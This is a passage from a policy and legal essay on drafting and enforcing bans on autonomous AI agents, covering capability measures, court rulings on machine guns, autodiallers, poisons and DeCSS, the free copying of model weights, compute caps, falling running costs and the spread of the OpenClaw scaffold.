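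Companies also can't yet compare their figures, since each uses its own code and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models do use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. An outside evaluator could make the figures comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

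Even then, perplexity could not reflect how models are assembled. The hobbyist's twenty copies have the same perplexity as one copy, however the scaffold connects them. The scaffold that nearly doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score left its perplexity unchanged. The hobbyist's agent gets its results from searches, checks and working code, none of which appear in a next-token prediction, so a perplexity calculated by averaging the predictions of several different models would miss them too. A law based on perplexity would rate an agent by its best component, much as the Commerce Department's 2006 formula rated an Ethernet cluster by its fastest computer. Regulators could still use perplexity to decide which models to control as components, but they would need the version of each model from before its later training, which developers of open-weight models do not always publish.

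### When expert judgement is enough

Legislators often manage without exact measurements. Drink-driving laws set a blood alcohol limit, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver was dangerous. Courts convicted sellers of nitrous oxide on expert evidence, without the brain scans that one scientist wanted. An AI law could use a rough test and leave experts to deal with its faults.

No measure of AI agents is both repeatable and hard to evade, the two qualities that make blood alcohol a good proxy for impairment. Officials can agree on a model's training compute, but someone can make a much better agent without adding to it. A realistic trial of an agent's work is harder to evade, but two laboratories might get very different scores. What an agent is permitted to do comes closest to being a usable proxy, because an inspector can check it in the code and logs. It would also cover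 a ten-line script that reorders stock, so a law would need to combine it with at least a rough test of ability.

Judgement works best when a company is applying for a licence. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on a single task, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. This would be weak evidence for a conviction, but a regulator could reasonably use it to decide what to ask for next, and METR later assessed AI research at Anthropic with much more internal information. Under a scheme like Aguirre's, the regulator could also refuse a licence while the doubt remained, because the company has to show that its system is safe.

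A prosecutor has to prove the case and cannot rely on questionnaires, because people who assemble agents at home do not fill them in. Expert evidence would still be enough for an agent far above the limit. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass at least 49 of 50 tasks only about once in 5,000 tests, so a score of 49 would leave little doubt that the agent's true rate was higher. Closer to the limit, honest experts could choose different test setups and reach opposite conclusions.

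## How would courts read the definition?

A judge has to decide which agents the statute's words cover before experts can argue about an agent's test scores. None of the proposed AI bans has become law, so the closest guidance comes from cases about rifles, telephone diallers and poisons. American judges in those cases often read a broad definition more narrowly than the government wanted, but their reasons apply much more to some AI definitions than to others.

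### Why a bump stock does not make a machine gun

Federal law has banned the possession of new machine guns since 1986. The 1934 definition covers a weapon that fires "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". A semi-automatic rifle loads the next round by itself but fires only once each time the shooter pulls the trigger. A bump stock replaces the part that rests against the shoulder with a casing in which the rest of the gun can slide. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the gun forward with the other hand. After each shot, the recoil throws the gun back and frees the trigger, then the push brings the gun forward so the trigger hits the finger again.

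An ordinary shooter can fire about 60 rounds a minute from a semi-automatic rifle, and a professional about 180. A bump stock raises the rate to between 400 and 800, close to that of the military's M16. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks to kill 58 people. ATF had decided on more than ten occasions that bump stocks did not create machine guns, but it reversed itself in 2018 and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two and sued to challenge the order.

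In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cargill. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion interpreted "function of the trigger" as the trigger movement that sets off the firing mechanism. The trigger has to reset between shots with or without a bump stock, so each shot requires a separate function of the trigger. Thomas added that even if one pull started the whole burst, the rifle would not fire "automatically", because the shooter must also keep up the right forward pressure with the other hand. ATF argued that the user of an ordinary machine gun has to keep pressing the trigger too. Thomas answered that holding down a trigger makes it function, whereas pushing on the front grip is an additional action.

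Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the phrase described what the shooter does, and the shooter starts a burst with one action. The president of the National Rifle Association, who suggested the phrase to Congress in 1934, explained it as a single pull of the trigger.

The government also argued that the narrow reading made the ban easy to evade. Thomas replied that the law still covered all traditional machine guns, and that a law can be useful without reaching everything its purpose might suggest. He added that Congress could have based the definition on a weapon's rate of fire but had not. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but conceded that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He wrote that the remedy was for Congress to amend the law.

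*Cargill* is therefore weak evidence against capability-based definitions, because the 1934 definition describes a mechanism. A definition based on rate of fire might have covered the bump stock. But people can also bump-fire an unmodified rifle, for example by hooking the trigger finger through a belt loop, and Thomas noted that they can reach similar speeds. A ban on any rifle that *can* fire 300 rounds a minute might then cover ordinary semi-automatics, unless it specified who was shooting and how. An AI law has to specify the scaffold for the same reason.

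### The owner who clicks "continue"

The ruling on "automatically" matters most for agents that have a person nominally in charge. Suppose a statute bans agents that carry out many steps automatically after a single instruction. The hobbyist edits the scaffold so it pauses before every step, then presses a key each time without reading the request. On Thomas's reasoning, each key press is a new instruction, so the agent never takes more than one step per instruction.

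Bump stocks developed in much the same way. The early Akins Accelerator used an internal spring to push the rifle forward. ATF classified it as a machine gun in 2006, but advised owners that it would stop being one if they removed the spring. Manufacturers then submitted designs in which the shooter's arm pushed the rifle forward instead, and ATF decided in ten letters that these were not machine guns. The government's *Brief for the Petitioners*, by Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, warned that the same logic would protect a fully automatic rifle if its maker added a button for the shooter to hold down with the other hand.

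An approval key is easy to add to a scaffold but tedious to press. If each of the hobbyist's twenty copies asked for approval once a minute for six weeks, somebody would have to press the key about 1.2 million times, or about once every two seconds if they slept eight hours a night. Most people would automate the key or approve steps in batches, and a court could treat either as automatic operation. In 2003 the Fifth Circuit held that a rifle was a machine gun because its owner had fitted a motorised fishing reel that worked the trigger repeatedly after one flick of a switch, just as a script would repeatedly press the approval key.

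The table compares the imagined statute with one that uses the British draft's phrase "nominal or perfunctory" for human involvement. The entries are predictions, since no court has ruled on either wording.

| What the person does | Ban on many steps "automatically after a single instruction" | Ban on systems that can act while human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a goal and checks on Sundays | Covered | Covered |
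| Runs a script that presses "continue" | Probably covered | Covered |
| Clicks once an hour, releasing hundreds of steps | Probably covered | Covered |
| Presses a key before every step without reading | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Reads and decides every request | Not covered | Possibly covered, because the agent could work without the reading |

Telephone law offers some support for the hobbyist with the key. According to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency's Robocall Ruling* (2018), a federal court in Nevada decided that a "Manual Clicker Application", in which people click on the recipients they want to dial, was not an automatic dialler. But people using that application make a small decision each time they choose a recipient, while the hobbyist makes none because they never read the requests.

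Courts sometimes look past a person whose role is only nominal. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), one man bought a gun on behalf of another. The Supreme Court treated the man who would end up with the gun as the real buyer, because otherwise anyone who could not pass a background check could have someone else buy the gun for them. The statute did not specify which of the two counted as the buyer, so the Court could consider the statute's purpose. The machine-gun definition left less room to do that, and an AI definition that specified the exact form of human input would leave just as little.

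### Phones that an app could convert

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler. The Act defines this as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers, using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that capacity included what equipment could do after a software change.

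In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that reading because it would have made every smartphone an autodialler. Anyone can download an app that dials automatically. Under that reading, someone who got a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and used it to text a party invitation could have broken federal law.

The judges thought it more useful to ask how much someone would have to change a device than to limit the Act to what the device can do at present. Any idea of capacity includes some further act, since even a phone with a dialling app does nothing until somebody opens the app. The change needed could be anything from flipping a switch to rebuilding the equipment. Wherever the line lay, the FCC could not draw it to include the phones that most American adults carried.

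This is the closest precedent for the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the Sanders–Casar summary. An open-weight model is like the phone, and the hobbyist's published scaffold is like the app. But the FCC was interpreting the single word "capacity". Here Congress would have written the language about easy modification itself, so a court could hardly decide that it had not meant to cover easily modified systems.

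A court could still decide what counts as easy, or as a modification. To keep a ban on possession from covering everyone with a copy of a strong open-weight model, a judge might hold that putting a model in a scaffold is using it rather than modifying it. The appeals court also mentioned a narrower reading of the telephone law, under which a call breaks the law only if the caller uses the phone's autodialling functions. That reading would spare people who own a convertible phone and dial by hand, but it would not help people under a law that bans possession.

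The Supreme Court interpreted the same definition in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, kept getting automated texts from the company about attempts to log in to one. The system stored and dialled numbers but did not use a random or sequential number generator. Duguid argued that the definition required a generator only for equipment that produces numbers, not for equipment that merely stores them.

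All nine justices sided with Facebook, as Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. Sotomayor's opinion relied partly on grammar, since a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list. It also relied on the consequences of Duguid's reading, which "would capture virtually all modern cell phones" and could expose their owners to penalties for speed dialling or sending automatic replies. Shanor notes that the decision meant the Act's autodialler ban could not cover the predictive dialling systems that now dominate telemarketing. Sotomayor accepted that number generators might be obsolete, but thought updating the law was up to Congress.

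Sotomayor wrote the narrow reading of "autodialler" in *Duguid* and argued for a broad reading of "machine gun" in *Cargill*. She relied on ordinary meaning in both cases, but a broad definition of an autodialler would have covered almost everyone with a mobile phone, while a broad definition of a machine gun would have covered people with rapid-fire rifles. Even judges who dislike loopholes would therefore worry about a definition of a forbidden agent that also covers ordinary chatbots.

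### Poison on a door knob

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, discovered that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child. On at least 24 occasions she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and copies its broad definition of a chemical weapon. The definition appeared to cover Bond's chemicals, because they could be lethal in high doses and she used them for revenge, which is not a peaceful purpose.

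In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice John Roberts held that the statute did not cover Bond's conduct. He reasoned that nobody speaking naturally would say she had used a chemical weapon, and that on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal crime. Because states normally deal with local assaults, the Court would not assume, without a clear statement, that Congress had taken over that job.

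Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but on constitutional grounds. He thought the definition was "utterly clear" and the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" was irrelevant, because defining a term has little point if judges can fall back on its usual meaning.

Scalia's objection is strong as a matter of drafting, but Roberts's view won a majority, so the choice of defined term matters in the AI bills. The American ones define "superintelligence". If prosecutors charged the hobbyist under such a definition, the defence could argue that no ordinary speaker would use that word for a program that runs a small online shop. A neutral label such as "covered agent" would not support that argument, because it has no ordinary meaning.

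The hobbyist could not rely heavily on *Bond*. Roberts called the case unusual and the analysis limited, and much of it concerned the division of power between the federal government and the states. Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault, but state criminal law would usually not cover an agent that kept accounts and harmed nobody. An online shop also trades across state lines, which Congress can regulate. In *Cargill*, ten years later, the majority quoted a more recent decision for the rule that courts must treat statutory definitions as "virtually conclusive".

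### What must the defendant know?

Harold Staples owned an AR-15 rifle that contained parts from an M16. Someone had filed away the metal stop that prevented fully automatic fire. Staples said that the rifle had never fired automatically in his possession and that he did not know it could. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court would not assume that Congress meant to imprison people for up to ten years over a gun they thought was legal.

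Under a ban on AI agents, this rule would protect a stranger who had just downloaded the hobbyist's scaffold and could not yet know what the agent could do. It would protect the hobbyist less after six weeks of Sunday checks, because the logs record what the agent did and when somebody read them. Deliberately avoiding the truth would not help either, since American courts generally treat that as knowledge.

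*McFadden v. United States* (2015) applied a similar rule to drugs that resemble banned ones. Stephen McFadden sold synthetic stimulants known as "bath salts". The Court held that prosecutors could prove knowledge by showing that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was. Alternatively, they could show that he knew which substance it was and what features made it an analogue, even if he didn't know that this made it illegal. Hiding the business from the police can be evidence of knowledge. In a case about an agent, a prosecutor might use a forum post in which the hobbyist joked that the agent was surely banned, or a test report that the hobbyist had read.

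Legislators can require prosecutors to prove less than knowledge if the statute says so clearly. Both the British draft and the Sanders–Casar bill cover recklessness, so a court could convict someone who knew of a serious risk and ignored it. If a statute doesn't specify the mental state required, judges are more likely to insist on actual knowledge, particularly when the sentence is as long as the 20 years in the Sanders–Casar bill.

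British courts are sometimes harsher. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who possessed a stun gun and said they thought it was a torch, because the offence did not require them to know what the device was. A court could not apply the same rule to the main offences in the British AI draft, which require intention or recklessness.

### Fair notice and the benefit of the doubt

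The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to limit arbitrary enforcement. A court can strike down a law that is too vague to meet these requirements, as Judge O'Connor did in August 2026 with ATF's list of factors for gun kits. A law can be broad without being vague. Scalia complained in *Bond* that the statute had been "merely broad" until the majority narrowed it, and that people would now have to "ponder the totality of the circumstances" to learn whether they had committed a felony.

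*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests that a ban drafted around hypothetical modifications could be struck down. The case concerned a federal provision that lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes that carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Supreme Court struck the provision down, but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a loose standard to what a person actually did.

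"Can easily be modified" would similarly require a judge to imagine a person with some level of skill, some scaffold and some amount of time, and then estimate how well the resulting agent would work. By contrast, a ban on running an agent unsupervised for more than a week would apply to an actual event, which a court could check in the logs. The Court noted in *McFadden* that a knowledge requirement also helps a law survive a vagueness challenge. People who know what their agent can do are less likely to be surprised that the law covers it.

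When doubt about a criminal law remains, judges can resolve it in the defendant's favour under the rule of lenity. A majority of the Fifth Circuit relied on lenity in ruling for Cargill, but the Supreme Court reached the same result without it. Prelogar and colleagues argued that lenity applies only to a "grievous ambiguity", when a court has used every other method and can still only guess what Congress intended. On that view, lenity would rarely decide a case. In the AI bills, the open question it is most likely to decide is whether "modified" includes connecting a model to a scaffold.

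### Who decides what the words mean?

For forty years, American judges had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), two weeks after it decided *Cargill*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can give weight to an agency's experience. The change did not affect the bump-stock case, because the government had not asked for deference. ATF still won the gun-kit case in 2025 without deference.

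*Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, would matter more for AI because officials would want to adjust a definition as models improved. If an AI agency announced that "autonomously" now included agents with an approval button, courts would not defer to that reading. But Congress can still give an agency explicit power to define a term or fill in details. A court would then check that the agency had stayed within that power and given good reasons.

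Congress can delegate the power to add items to a list enforced by criminal penalties. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court allowed the Attorney General to place new drugs on the controlled schedules temporarily, because the statute limited when and how he could do so. The same approach could support an official list of models that work as expert agents in a named scaffold.

### How a British court might differ

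British judges also begin with the words, but they give more weight to what Parliament was trying to achieve. A 1990 Act regulated the creation of human embryos outside the body and defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to create embryos by cloning, which involves no fertilisation. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Act covered cloned embryos. Parliament had wanted to regulate all embryos created outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation because it knew of no other way to make one.

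Under that approach, Alito's concession about the Congress of 1934 might have decided *Cargill* for the government. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach when it held that an indirect effect on the brain was enough to make a substance psychoactive. A British judge would probably be unsympathetic to a hobbyist who pressed a key a million times to stay outside a ban.

A purposive reading can also help a defendant. The Abortion Act 1967 protected only terminations carried out by a doctor. By the 1970s, nurses were performing most of the steps in a new procedure under a doctor's instructions. In *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981), the House of Lords decided by three to two that a doctor who started the treatment and remained responsible for it had carried it out. Someone who sets an agent's goals and follows its work closely, unlike the hobbyist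 who checks on it only on Sundays, could argue by analogy that a person is doing the work with the agent's help.

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They can declare that it conflicts with the right to clear criminal law under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament changes it. Section 5(4) of the British draft, which refers to "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, would therefore be safer in a British statute than in an American one.

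### Old words and new machines

American courts do not read every functional definition as narrowly as those in *Cargill*, *ACA International*, *Duguid* and *Bond*. In *VanDerStok* the Supreme Court accepted that a box of parts can be a gun, and Prelogar and colleagues cite two other cases in which it refused to let clever engineering defeat a law. A company called Aereo captured television broadcasts with thousands of dime-sized antennas, each assigned to a single viewer. It argued that it did not need the copyright owners' permission because no single transmission went "to the public". In 2014 the Court treated the service as no different from one with a single large antenna. In 2020 it held that a polluter could not escape the need for a permit by moving a pipe back a few yards so that the waste passed through groundwater before reaching the sea.

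The Supreme Court's Aereo decision, which concerned a system of many small antennas, is the best precedent for a prosecutor faced with many small models that do the work of one large one. Aereo lost because the Court considered what the whole system did for its customers, whereas the bump-stock owners won because the Court considered how many times a trigger moved. Courts would probably read a definition based on what an assembled agent does the way the Court read the law in Aereo, provided the definition does not also cover things that millions of people own. These cases are unrepresentative, however, because the Supreme Court mostly hears disputes that have divided lower courts. Judges apply many functional definitions every year without controversy.

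In each case the government lost, the court read the law narrowly, but officials had also stretched existing words to cover something the legislators had not had in mind. In 2018 ATF applied a definition from 1934 to a device that it had repeatedly declared lawful. In 2015 the FCC applied a definition from 1991 to smartphones. The prosecutors in *Bond* used a law about chemical warfare against a jealous wife. Judges could reasonably reply that changing the law was a job for Congress. A new ban that explicitly included agents assembled from lawful models would avoid that objection.

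The advantage might not last long. At the recent rate of doubling, the length of the tasks AI can finish would grow about a thousandfold in the three years after a ban took effect. By then, people would be assembling agents in ways the drafters had not foreseen, and an official who asked a court to stretch the definition to cover them would be in the same position as ATF.

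## What changes when the forbidden thing can be copied for nothing?

Suppose a court reads a ban on assembled agents as its drafters intended and convicts the hobbyist. Police can seize the computer and close the chip-rental account, which stops the shop's agent. But the scaffold is still on the public code site, and everyone who downloaded the model still has it. Gun and drug laws work partly because each new gun or dose takes materials and labour to make, whereas a file can be copied for almost nothing.

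### The second copy

| Item | What a second one takes | What police gain by seizing one |
|---|---|---|
| Polymer80's pistol kit | Another box of parts and about 21 minutes of work | One gun fewer |
| A batch of methamphetamine | A fresh delivery of precursors | One batch fewer |
| The hobbyist's scaffold | A download of a second or so | Evidence, but no cut in supply |
| A model with 100 billion parameters | A download of about 13 minutes on a fast connection | Evidence, but no cut in supply |
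| A running agent | More computing time | One agent fewer, until somebody restarts it |

The 13-minute figure is for a 100-gigabyte file, at one byte per parameter, sent over a connection of one gigabit per second. Everyone who receives the file can pass it on. If the number of copies doubled every day, one file would become a million in 20 days. A person working nonstop and assembling a pistol every 21 minutes would need 40 years to make a million.

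One publication can therefore supply as many people as a whole industry could. Courts often judge suppliers by quantity, as they did with Sonny Chapman's 408 canisters of laughing gas. But the hobbyist published one scaffold, and the site's download count would miss any copies people passed to each other.

Copying also weakens recalls. Britain's amnesty for convertible blank-firing pistols made sense because an owner who hands in a pistol no longer has it, whereas someone who hands in a model on a memory stick can keep another copy. Developers could give each download a kind of serial number by altering a few parameters differently in each one. This would help a little, because investigators could tell from a seized copy who first downloaded it, but not how many people had copied it since.

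A judge could order a hobbyist to delete every copy of a published model, but nobody could prove that none remained, and the hobbyist could download the files again the next day. A destruction order would work much better against a company that has never published its weights and keeps them in a few data centres. A government therefore has most of its control over a model before the weights are published.

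### The DVD code

American courts faced this problem a quarter-century ago. Film studios protected DVDs with an encryption system called CSS, and only licensed players had the keys. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs so that users could copy the films.

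Hundreds of websites posted DeCSS within months. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, included the code in an online article about it. The studios wrote to many of the sites demanding that they remove it. Some refused, and in January 2000 the studios sued Corley.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 defines forbidden tools by their function. Nobody may offer the public a technology, or any "component, or part thereof", if it is designed primarily to get around the controls on access to a copyrighted work, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for that purpose. Congress restricted the tools because it feared that copyright owners could no longer find and stop everyone making copies.

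In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judges agreed that computer code can be speech, since programmers read it and use it to explain ideas. But unlike a recipe, which does nothing until a cook reads it, code also makes a computer act at the click of a mouse. Because the order targeted what DeCSS did, the court applied a fairly lenient test, which required the restriction to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening much more speech than necessary.

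The ease of copying helped the studios in court. The trial judge had written that a publisher could once trace pirated books to a printing press and shut it down, but that anyone who received DeCSS could pass on perfect copies, so its spread was potentially "exponential rather than linear". The Second Circuit quoted this passage to explain why the program's function should limit its protection as speech. A ban on publication is therefore easier to justify when copying is easy, even though it is also harder to enforce.

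The order did not remove DeCSS from the internet. After a preliminary ruling, Corley took down the code but kept links to other sites and urged more people to post it. The Second Circuit acknowledged that the program was still widely available nearly two years later. The trial judge knew that copies were already circulating when he issued the permanent order, which he intended partly as a warning to others. It may have deterred some of them, but we can't tell from the case how many.

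The 1998 Act is still a useful precedent for a ban on scaffolds, because it defines software by function and survived a free-speech challenge. Under similar wording, a court could find that the hobbyist had designed the scaffold primarily to run an agent without supervision. The defence in *Corley* argued that Johansen wanted to play DVDs on Linux, an operating system with no licensed player, but the trial judge considered his motive irrelevant. A court might also consider it irrelevant that a hobbyist only wanted help with a shop. However, DeCSS did one thing, which anybody could check with a disc, whereas the scaffold's abilities depend on the model that a stranger adds.

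The trial judge set a stricter test for links. A person was liable only if they knew the forbidden program was on the linked site, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and linked to it in order to spread it. Somebody who posted the scaffold's address on a forum so that others could run it might meet all three conditions. The Second Circuit left open whether the Constitution requires a test that strict.

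It also discussed an earlier case about a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow it "with no second-guessing". The court in that case held that the program, as marketed, was not protected speech, so the government could require the sellers to register. A company that advertises an agent as needing no human judgement could be in a similar position.

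### Snuffle, an encryption program with a missing part

The encryption cases include an even closer parallel to a scaffold without a model. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that American export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn a text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a published hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to demonstrate this.

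Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one. The State Department still classified it as a munition and told Bernstein to get a licence before exporting it, which could include putting it online. Officials were controlling a short program that turned a freely available component into a restricted product, as a ban on publishing the hobbyist's scaffold would.

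In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The rules required a licence before publication, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no appeal to a court. The majority called its ruling narrow and expressed no view on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, because most people want encryption software for what it does.

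According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later in 1999 so that more judges could hear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court dismissed the appeal in 2000. A trial judge ended the case in 2003 by holding that Bernstein lacked standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for students. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter containing the code, but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Constitution protects source code. It said judges should still consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that the government must show that the harm is real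 and that its rule "will in fact alleviate" it. The court sent the case back to the trial judge because the government had changed its export rules.

The encryption rules mostly held back people who asked for permission. Bernstein presented evidence that some scholars had censored their own work, and the Ninth Circuit found that the rules had discouraged valuable research. Yet a foreign reader could type in the program from a printed book. The government relaxed the controls in 2000, though no final court ruling had required it to.

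These decisions suggest that an American ban on publishing a scaffold would be safer in court than a licensing system, unless the licensing system had clear criteria, short deadlines and judicial review. Even a ban might fail the test in *Junger* if any strong model could rewrite the scaffold in an afternoon, because removing one version would do little good. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, while people can learn very little by reading billions of parameters. But none of these courts considered weights, so a developer could still argue that publishing them communicates something to other researchers.

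### Copying is free, but running is not

DeCSS could run on an ordinary home computer, while a strong AI model may need a rack of specialised chips. Someone could copy the model's files a million times, but each running copy would still need computing power. A limit on running speed might therefore restrict the number of agents even if the files were widely copied.

A model's size gives a rough estimate of the power needed. To produce one token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N counts only that part. For a model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second, the requirement is

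2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP per second

Aguirre's speed cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would allow ten million such copies if the chips worked at full efficiency. The table shows how this number changes with the model's size and the share of the chips' arithmetic that does useful work.

| Active parameters | FLOP per second for one copy | Copies under the cap at full efficiency | Copies under the cap at 10% efficiency |
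|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10^12 | 100 million | 10 million |
| 100 billion | 10^13 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 10^14 | 1 million | 100,000 |

By Aguirre's higher estimate of what a GPT-4-class model needs, the cap would allow between 10,000 and 100,000 copies, which is still enough for a large organisation. Ten million copies running day and night would work as many hours as 42 million people with 40-hour weeks. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many copies of an AI could run at once, puts the number of full-time workers in the United States at 135 million in 2024. The cap is meant to keep any one system from becoming too powerful, yet it would allow one that works almost a third as many hours as the country's full-time workforce.

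Full efficiency is unrealistic because chips also have to move data. At one byte per parameter, they must read 100 gigabytes of weights for every token, or five terabytes a second for a single copy of the model. Operators reduce the reading per token by producing tokens for many conversations each time the chips read the weights. Because of constraints like these, Jason Li of Epoch AI proposed in November 2026 comparing hardware for running models by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

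By that broader measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The same amount of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A cap that counts only FLOP per second would loosen at that pace even if regulators never changed it.

The total number of chips also limits how many agents can run. Li estimated in October that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models (summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*). A cap on each system would not limit the total. If 100,000 hobbyists each ran twenty copies, there would be two million agents running, with every hobbyist far below the cap.

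The cost of running models is therefore a good argument for controlling large fleets, because anyone who wants a million capable agents needs an expensive data centre, and officials can find its owner. The argument is much weaker for the hobbyist, whose twenty copies would need 2×10^14 FLOP per second at full efficiency, about a fifth of what one H100 can deliver. In practice, the copies would probably need several chips, mainly to hold the model in memory.

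### How long will agents stay expensive?

Running costs are also falling quickly. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

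If the hobbyist's agent cost $1,000 to run for six weeks, then at Epoch AI's rate the same performance would cost about $77 a year later and $6 after two years. At a fivefold annual decline, it would cost $200 and then $40. The rate varies a lot between tasks. An earlier study cited in *The Price of Progress* found that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. The cost of running a shop for six weeks may not follow any of these trends, since a benchmark question takes far less time.

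A government may have a little more time if the best models stay closed. Since January 2026, the strongest open-weight models have trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's overall index, about the same gap as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in hacking is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, is the one that built working attacks on Firefox.

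Other tests suggest a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private results may be a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

These gaps are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. If the length of the tasks AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, open models that trail closed ones by four to seven months can finish tasks between a quarter and a half as long. A regulator could treat a closed model's test results as an early warning, since people will probably be able to download a model with similar abilities within a year. Once that model is released, the government could restrict later releases but couldn't withdraw the copies people already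 have.

A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run at home. The investor Tunguz reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home graphics card. People who want to run the largest open models therefore depend on companies that own or rent out large machines.

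Smaller models catch up, though. Epoch AI's latest listed estimate, from August 2025, is that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the evidence is two sets of exam questions, a combined index and a ranking based on users' votes. None of these shows whether such a model could run a business for six weeks, and the estimate is now more than a year old. But if agents follow the same pattern, the hobbyist could soon run one at home without renting any chips, and no supplier would have a record of it.

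## Could a ban reach people who assemble agents at home?

The best-documented case of people assembling agents at home is OpenClaw, a free scaffold that connects a language model to its owner's email, files, calendar and web browser. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. OpenClaw contains no model, so each user connects one, such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The user then gives the agent instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp.

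### How OpenClaw spread

Hobbyists had assembled agents before, and O'Reilly, a technology publisher, compares the excitement over OpenClaw to the arrival of AutoGPT in April 2023. OpenClaw spread much further. In early 2026 it gained 25,000 stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) in a single day. By mid-February it had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history, with about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies made by other users) by 26 August. Some contributors were not programmers, but had a particular problem, asked an agent to write the code and finished it with help from the maintainers.

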